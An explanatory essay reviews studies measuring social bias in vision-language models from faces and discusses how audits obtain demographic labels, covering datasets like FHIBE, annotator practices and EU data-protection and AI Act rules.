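Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both now have successors. They collected 48 photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations. They then used an image editor, Google's Nano Banana Pro, to make ten versions of each photograph, showing a man and a woman from each of five racial groups with the same clothes, pose, lighting and background.

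The label on each face is the instruction that Chen and colleagues gave the image editor. In their checks, 97.9% of the pictures showed the intended race and gender. That is surprisingly high for a set with Latino and Middle Eastern faces, which people often confuse, so the editor may have made faces that are unusually typical of their group. A model might respond less to faces that are harder to classify.

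Edits can also change more than race or gender. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new face may look older or have a different expression, and that the editor sometimes altered hair or collars. They ran several checks for such effects, and their main results held. They still describe the results as differences under this editing procedure, not as the effect of race or gender alone.

To see how much the surroundings matter, they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about the edited pictures with its answers about VisBias, a collection of ordinary photographs. They used a score that is zero when a group gets the same mix of answers as everyone else and rises as the mix diverges. These are the scores for four of the groups:

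| Group | Salary, ordinary photographs | Salary, edited faces | Education, ordinary photographs | Education, edited faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

When only the face changed, every group's answers about salary were closer to the overall mix, which suggests that much of the difference in ordinary photographs comes from other features. The education scores for Black and Latino people rose, as we would expect if their surroundings had obscured an effect of the face. But the two collections also show different people, and this kind of score tends to be higher in small samples, so we can't determine exactly how much the surroundings contribute from this comparison.

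### Do different questions give the same result?

Chen and colleagues also showed the models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person appeared to earn more, which appeared more educated and which the user would feel more comfortable approaching. The models had to choose one. The table shows roughly how often the favoured group won, averaged over all pairs of groups, in percent. I have converted these from a score that measures distance from an even split:

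| Model | Earns more | More educated | More comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 92 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 89 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 | 89 | 68 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88 | 75 | 79 |

With about 48 comparisons for each pair of groups, a model that chose at random would score about 56%. On income, the models often chose White men and seldom chose Black women. These figures measure how consistent the choices were, not how large a difference the model would estimate between two people. A model that always guessed that men earn $100 more than women would choose the man every time.

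Chen and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the positions of the pictures the second time, and discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. Refusing to guess a stranger's income from a face is arguably the best response, so the table leaves out many of the cases where the models did well.

The direction of the gap depended on the question. Models tended to choose men as the higher earners but women as more comfortable to approach. GPT-5's results for education even reversed with the format. It tended to choose men as more educated when it compared two pictures, but gave women higher levels when it saw one picture at a time and picked from four levels. If GPT-5 had a settled view that men are better educated, changing the format shouldn't reverse the result.

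A model's guess about who earns more is also different from a view about who should earn more. Men earn more than women on average, so a model could choose the man because of what it learned about wages. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing a value by giving models a photograph and a short biography and asking them to recommend a salary. They paired every picture with the same 50 biographies for its occupation, 24,000 combinations in all, so the qualifications were the same for each face. Changing the face still changed the recommended salary. Some models recommended much less for chief executives who weren't White, but the racial gaps were smaller or reversed in other occupations. That looks more like an association between chief executives and White people than a general belief that White people deserve more. A few very large salaries can also shift an average a lot.

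### Melange: did the model notice the attribute?

Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, tested whether models decline to choose between two people when they have no grounds to choose. They started with BBQ, a set of written questions about stereotypes. In one question, a European man and a Black man approach someone outside a theatre, and the model must say who was trying to buy drugs. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". Rezaei and colleagues replaced the written descriptions with generated pictures of both people, and the models could answer "left", "right" or "unknown".

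A vision-language model labelled the perceived age, gender and race of each generated person, and human reviewers then checked the pictures. Rezaei and colleagues used these labels to match the two people in each pair. In a question about wealth, for example, both might be elderly White women. If the model made mistakes that the reviewers missed, some pairs would differ in more than the attribute being tested.

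All 23 models answered "unknown" less often with pictures than with text, by 29 percentage points on average. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate of "unknown" answers fell from 95.0% to 85.2%, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B's fell from 47.7% to 6.6%. When models chose someone in a picture, they chose the person who fitted the stereotype about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. The 73% figure excludes questions about wealth and most questions about race, because Rezaei and colleagues labelled stereotypes only where they considered the group visible.

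A model might also answer "unknown" because it can't tell the two people apart. To check this, Rezaei and colleagues asked seven of the models direct questions, such as which person looked wealthier, without an "unknown" option. The table shows how often the answers matched the intended attribute:

| Attribute | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Gender | 99.7 |
| Age | 98.7 |
| Race | 93.8 |
| Disability | 90.7 |
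| Physical appearance | 89.4 |
| Wealth | 86.2 |
| Religion | 84.8 |

Few audits include a check like this. It rules out poor image recognition as the main reason the models differ, because LLaVA-OneVision-7B identified the attribute as accurately as models that answered "unknown" far more often. But a model that can identify the wealthier person when asked may still have based another answer on something else, such as a frown. Rezaei and colleagues did not control for expression or clothing colour, and the image generator may have drawn some groups with more smiles or brighter clothes than others.

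Models answered "unknown" most often for race and religion, and least often for age and physical appearance, perhaps because developers put more effort into preventing racial and religious stereotypes. Nobody can see a person's religion, so the models' 84.8% accuracy suggests that the image generator added visible signs, such as headwear, to the pictures. The religion results may therefore not apply to the many believers who don't wear such signs.

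Melange probably makes stereotyped answers more common than they would be with everyday photographs. Rezaei and colleagues kept only questions about visible differences, removed unclear pictures and placed two contrasting people side by side. A model that chooses someone has little else to base the choice on, so it is likely to use the contrast. But an obvious contrast might make some models more cautious. Adding pairs of people from the same group would help show whether a model tends to guess even without the contrast, because it would then choose someone from those pairs just as often.

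Small differences between models may not mean much either. The rate of "unknown" for the same model differs by up to 8.5 points between Rezaei and colleagues' main results and their perception check.

### What can FairLens conclude from inherited labels?

In FairLens, Khazaie and colleagues found that unsupported guesses were a bigger problem than unequal treatment. Some of their questions state the relevant evidence, for example that a candidate is qualified, and a sound answer follows it. When a face can't answer the question, the only sound answer is "cannot tell". These are the results for four of the eight models:

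| Model | Sound answers (%) | Roles or statuses assigned without evidence (%) | Largest gap between groups in those assignments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8 | 31.9 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9 | 99.0 | 0.7 |

Llama 3.2 Vision had the smallest gap between groups because it guessed about nearly everyone. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have ranked it first, even though it was the worst model.

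The first two columns of results don't depend on demographic labels. If UTKFace had mislabelled every face, Llama 3.2 Vision would still have guessed 99% of the time. Only the gaps depend on the labels, which came from an algorithm and a human check. The gaps can show that a model responds differently to faces labelled Black or White, but not how it treats people who identify with those groups. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the models' answers, they will usually make the gaps look smaller, so the small gaps in FairLens are weak evidence of equal treatment. Khazaie and colleagues also give no confidence intervals, so some of the gaps could be due to chance.

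Even a reliable gap between groups could be hard to interpret as an attitude of the model. In FairLens, Qwen3-VL gave adverse answers about hiring for 1.4% of men and 0.3% of women. In Chen and colleagues' study, a different Qwen3-VL model guessed higher salaries for men than for women. Someone who read only the first study could conclude that Qwen models favour women, and someone who read only the second could conclude the opposite.

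GPT-5.2 had the smallest average gap in adverse answers, at 0.2 points. But only 67.4% of its answers about hiring were sound, even though most of those questions state the evidence. Refusals may partly explain this, because FairLens counts a response outside the listed options as unsound but not as adverse. A model that often refuses can therefore have a small gap even if it judged few people.

### Laboratories' own bias tests

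AI companies also report bias tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model generally does as well as Opus 4.7, or better, in several areas, including "bias & integrity". Anthropic also describes Claude Sonnet 5 as similar to its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity. These claims about test performance are much more modest than claims about values. They also compare each model only with older ones, so they would be true even if the old and new models were equally biased. Neither statement identifies the groups or who labelled them.

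OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has a section on "first-person fairness", which means fairness towards the person using the chatbot. The labels in such a test describe users, and an auditor can signal a user's group with a name instead of a photograph, so nobody has to judge a face. But Tonneau and colleagues found that a model may not connect the name with the intended group. A good result also wouldn't show how the model describes strangers in pictures.

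## How can auditors get better labels?

Auditors who want better labels can ask people to describe themselves or get more information out of annotators. Self-reports don't show how strangers see someone, and extra annotators won't correct a mistake that they all make. These are the main options:

| Option | What it fixes | What it doesn't fix | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a test set from people who describe themselves | Labels that contradict how people identify | Ignorance of how strangers see them | About $74 per published image for FHIBE |
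| Ask a sample of people how they identify | Unknown error rates | Wrong labels on everyone else | A few thousand dollars per group, plus legal work and checks |
| Hire more annotators per picture | Careless answers and lucky votes | Mistakes that most annotators share | Rises with the number of judgements |
| Hire annotators in the places that matter to the audit | Judgements by the wrong public | Cues that the picture leaves out | Recruitment and translation |
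| Let annotators answer "unsure" | Guesses that look like firm labels | Lack of information about unclear people | Smaller groups to compare |
| Publish every annotator's answer | Hidden disagreement | The disagreement itself | Very little |
| Write "perceived as" | Confusion between perception and identity | Errors in the labels | Longer sentences |

### Paying people to describe themselves

FHIBE, which Sony AI released in November 2025, is probably the most thorough attempt to build a test set from self-reports. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Xiang and colleagues recruited participants through companies that find people online, and each participant could submit up to ten photographs of themselves, including old ones.

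Participants reported their pronouns and ancestry instead of their gender and race. Xiang and colleagues chose pronouns because people tend to share them publicly, while gender identity and sex can be more sensitive. They chose ancestry because racial categories vary between countries. These answers can't always be converted into race and gender labels. A Black American might answer "Africa", "Americas" or both, and a trans man and a cisgender man may both use "he". Participants could also answer in their own words, an option that Fabris and colleagues had not found in any of the datasets they surveyed. To protect privacy, the published data shows these answers only as "Not Listed".

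Sony spent roughly $308,500 on FHIBE's photographs, much of it on images that will not be used. Xiang and colleagues rejected 6,868 images for poor quality or for not meeting the specifications, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms.

They removed another 3,848 because they suspected the person who submitted the picture was not the person in it. The median participant earned 12 times the local minimum wage, and the recruiting companies paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people. This gave fraudsters a reason to submit pictures of those people. When someone submits a stranger's photograph, the "self-reported" ancestry is a guess or an invention.

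Some false labels probably remain. Xiang and colleagues searched more carefully for pictures of 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online. The same rate would give nearly 60 more among the roughly 1,600 people they didn't check this way, although some people may have posted their own pictures. The incentives were strongest for rare groups, so the false labels could be concentrated in the groups with the fewest people in an audit.

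FHIBE also leaves many people out. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that the project excluded minors and residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. The four states were probably excluded because they have privacy laws that cover biometric data. Participants also had to pass a short English test. The project aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups based on age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people and too few with lighter skin. Only 4.4% of the images come from Europe and 4.2% from Latin America and the Caribbean, so a company testing a product for German pensioners would find few relevant images.

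### Why record both skin tone and ancestry?

Xiang and colleagues found much larger performance gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of them. Part of this increase comes from splitting the groups further. A group's average lies between the averages of its parts, so splitting can widen the gap between the best- and worst-served groups but can't narrow it. Adding ancestry regions to pronouns, age and skin tone also raises the number of groups from 92 to 275, which makes extreme results more likely by chance.

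Still, combining labels can reveal failures that a single label would hide. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on people with African ancestry and fairly light skin (type II) who use the pronoun "he". Another detector, MTCNN, did best on people with the same ancestry and skin type who use "she". An audit by skin type alone would have mixed both groups with Europeans and Asians of the same skin type.

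### Casual Conversations

The main alternatives to FHIBE are Meta's two Casual Conversations datasets, in which paid participants talk to a camera. Participants reported their own age and gender, but trained annotators judged their skin tone. Neither dataset records race or ancestry.

| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,981 | 3,011 | 5,567 |
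| Material | 10,318 photographs | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos |
| Main locations | Africa 45%, Asia and Oceania 41% | United States 100% | Asia and Oceania 50%, Latin America 43% |
| Self-reported labels | Age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and others | Age, gender | Age, gender, disability, language and others |
| Source of skin tone labels | The participants | Annotators | Annotators |
| Visual variety score | 69.6 | 28.7 | 41.9 |

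An auditor who uses Casual Conversations relies on self-reports to compare women with men, but on perceived labels to compare darker with lighter skin. The dataset's second version has almost three times as many people as FHIBE, which helps when comparing small groups, but none of its videos come from Africa or Europe.

Xiang and colleagues calculated a variety score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a collection contains. Two scraped collections, FACET and MIAP, scored 93.5 and 151.2, higher than all three self-reported collections. People in the second Casual Conversations dataset mostly sit indoors and face the camera, with only their head and shoulders visible. A detector that finds all of them might still miss someone half hidden in a crowd, so it makes sense to use a self-reported test set alongside a scraped one.

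### Getting more out of annotators

Adding annotators makes a label more stable, but often by less than one might expect. Suppose 60% of the relevant public would call a face Latino and 40% would call it White. A majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators would produce the label "Latino" 65% of the time, and a vote of nine would do so 73% of the time. The auditor would pay three times as much and still get "White" for more than a quarter of such faces.

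Auditors could save money by adding annotators only where the first three disagree. Garcia's workers were unanimous about ethnicity for 50.9% of people. If the auditor hired seven more annotators for each of the other people, the average would be 6.4 judgements per person instead of 10. Some unanimous votes would be due to chance, so it would be worth sending a random sample of those faces to more annotators too.

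Which annotators auditors hire can matter as much as how many. Schumann and colleagues found that even skin tone labels differed between annotators' countries, and FHIBE's quality checks suggest that labels also vary between annotation companies. For visible traits, the annotators within each company agreed on more than 80% of labels, but agreement between companies was only about 70%, which an auditor who hired a single company would not have seen. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, describe scores above 75% as generally acceptable for such labels.

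An audit of how Brazilians see people needs Brazilian annotators, preferably recruited through more than one company. Recruiting specific groups can be hard. Sony asked for annotators of varied age, pronouns and ancestry, but relaxed the requirement when its suppliers couldn't always find them.

Publishing the individual answers lets other people check how much the result depends on which annotators labelled the faces. FHIBE includes each annotator's answers under an anonymous code, along with their age group, pronouns and ancestry if they disclosed them. An auditor can then draw one answer per face at random, calculate the gap between groups, and repeat the process a thousand times. If the gap often changes direction, the result is weak, which the majority labels alone would not have shown.

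An "unsure" option works best when it lets annotators say whether the picture is unclear or the categories don't fit the person. A sharper photograph would help with a blurred face, but not with someone who looks neither clearly male nor clearly female. FACET has a separate answer for each case, so its users can report results for each separately.

A company that tests a model on its own users' photographs can best check its labels by asking a random sample of those users how they identify. If annotators' labels match the answers of 70% of people in a group, a sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Error rates differ between groups, so each one needs its own sample. People who refuse to answer may differ from those who answer.

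Auditors can rarely get self-descriptions from the people in scraped photographs, but they can mix in pictures of people who have described themselves and see how annotators label them. At FHIBE's average price of $10.75 per submitted image, one picture each of 400 people in each of seven groups would cost about $30,000, before legal work and checks. The added pictures should resemble the scraped ones as closely as possible, because annotators may label clear portraits more accurately. Auditors can then use the results to help correct a measured gap.

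The easiest thing to improve is the wording. An auditor can write "people perceived as Black by three US annotators" once, then use a shorter term such as "Black-annotated" throughout. The qualification also belongs in the abstract and charts, because some readers won't see the methods section.

### What does EU law allow?

The GDPR prohibits organisations from processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception applies. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists explicit consent, substantial public interest and research among the exceptions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* gives the full list of specially protected data, which does not include gender or age, so companies can collect both under the ordinary rules.

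Guessing someone's race probably doesn't avoid the restriction on sensitive data. A photograph isn't automatically sensitive data, according to the explanatory note in VeraSafe's *Recital 51 Protecting sensitive personal data*. But if an annotator writes "Black" next to an identifiable face, the label is meant to reveal racial origin, even if it is wrong. According to the same note, the EU's use of the term "racial origin" doesn't mean it accepts theories of separate human races.

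The EU's AI Act contains a special permission to use such data for finding and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning companies that develop AI for uses such as hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. It applies only where processing the data is strictly necessary, and an organisation must meet six conditions:

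- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
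- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

These conditions protect people but make audits harder to check. Sony published FHIBE's labels on the basis of consent, but a company that relies on Article 4a can't publish its own. It may also be unable to share them with an outside auditor, unless an auditor working on its behalf doesn't count as another party. Once the company has deleted the labels, nobody can repeat the test. Article 4a may also not cover academics who study a company's model, who would then need consent or the GDPR's research exception.

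Article 4a doesn't oblige companies to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. Separate rules require them to do so for high-risk systems, but the amendment postponed these rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can already use Article 4a's permission to prepare for them. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 that the permission stay limited to what is strictly necessary, and the final text keeps that limit.

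The AI Act also bans systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data such as a face. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and the 2026 amendment left this part unchanged. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that labels may be needed to ensure a dataset represents all groups fairly. An auditor can therefore run a race classifier over a lawfully acquired test set, but a shop could not use the same classifier to sort its customers by race. The ban does not cover sorting people by skin colour or inferring their gender or age, though other rules may apply.

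For scraped photographs, the harder condition to meet could be that they were "lawfully acquired". A separate ban covers untargeted scraping of faces to build facial recognition databases. The Commission says this ban doesn't apply to collections used for training or testing in which nobody is identified. But the GDPR still applies, so a collection can be unlawful even if the ban doesn't cover it.

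The GDPR may change. On 21 October, national governments agreed on a position on simplifying it, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### Is it safer not to collect the data?

Identity data can harm the people who provide it. Hutiri and Hoag warn that others could use FHIBE's images to make deepfakes, or discriminate against participants because of their pronouns. Participants could answer "prefer not to say" when asked about their pronouns and detailed ancestry, and Sony publishes disability and pregnancy data only as overall figures. Users must agree not to identify participants, who can withdraw at any time.

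Hutiri and Hoag compare the remaining risk to that of posting pictures and personal information on social media. This seems a little optimistic, because few people post their ancestry, age and pronouns in a searchable file. Withdrawal may not undo the exposure. Xiang and colleagues note that other datasets kept circulating after their creators retracted them.

The usual reply is that a company with no data on race can't find a racial gap, so it is unlikely to fix one. Andrus and colleagues make this point in the title of their interview study, *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Raji's follow-up to Gender Shades supports this. Microsoft had nearly closed the gap that auditors had measured, but it still had a large gap in age estimation, which the auditors had not tested.

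This is a strong argument for test sets built from volunteers, but a much weaker one for recording every user's race, which exposes far more people and often isn't necessary to detect a large gap. A company could start with a few hundred paid volunteers per group and recruit more only if the results are unclear. But people with the most to fear from disclosure, such as trans people in hostile countries, may be the least willing to volunteer, so a model's failures on them could go unnoticed.

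### A short reporting checklist

An audit should report:

1. What each label stands for (identity, appearance or something else) and why that suits the question.
2. Who or what assigned it, including the name and version of any software.
3. How many annotators judged each item, where they live and how the auditor recruited them.
4. What the annotators saw, the exact question and all the answer options.
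5. How far they agreed within each group, with their individual answers if possible.
6. How many people had no clear label, and the model's results for them.
7. How often labels matched self-reports in each group, or that nobody checked.
8. Whether the main result survives plausible labelling errors, including errors related to the model's own mistakes.
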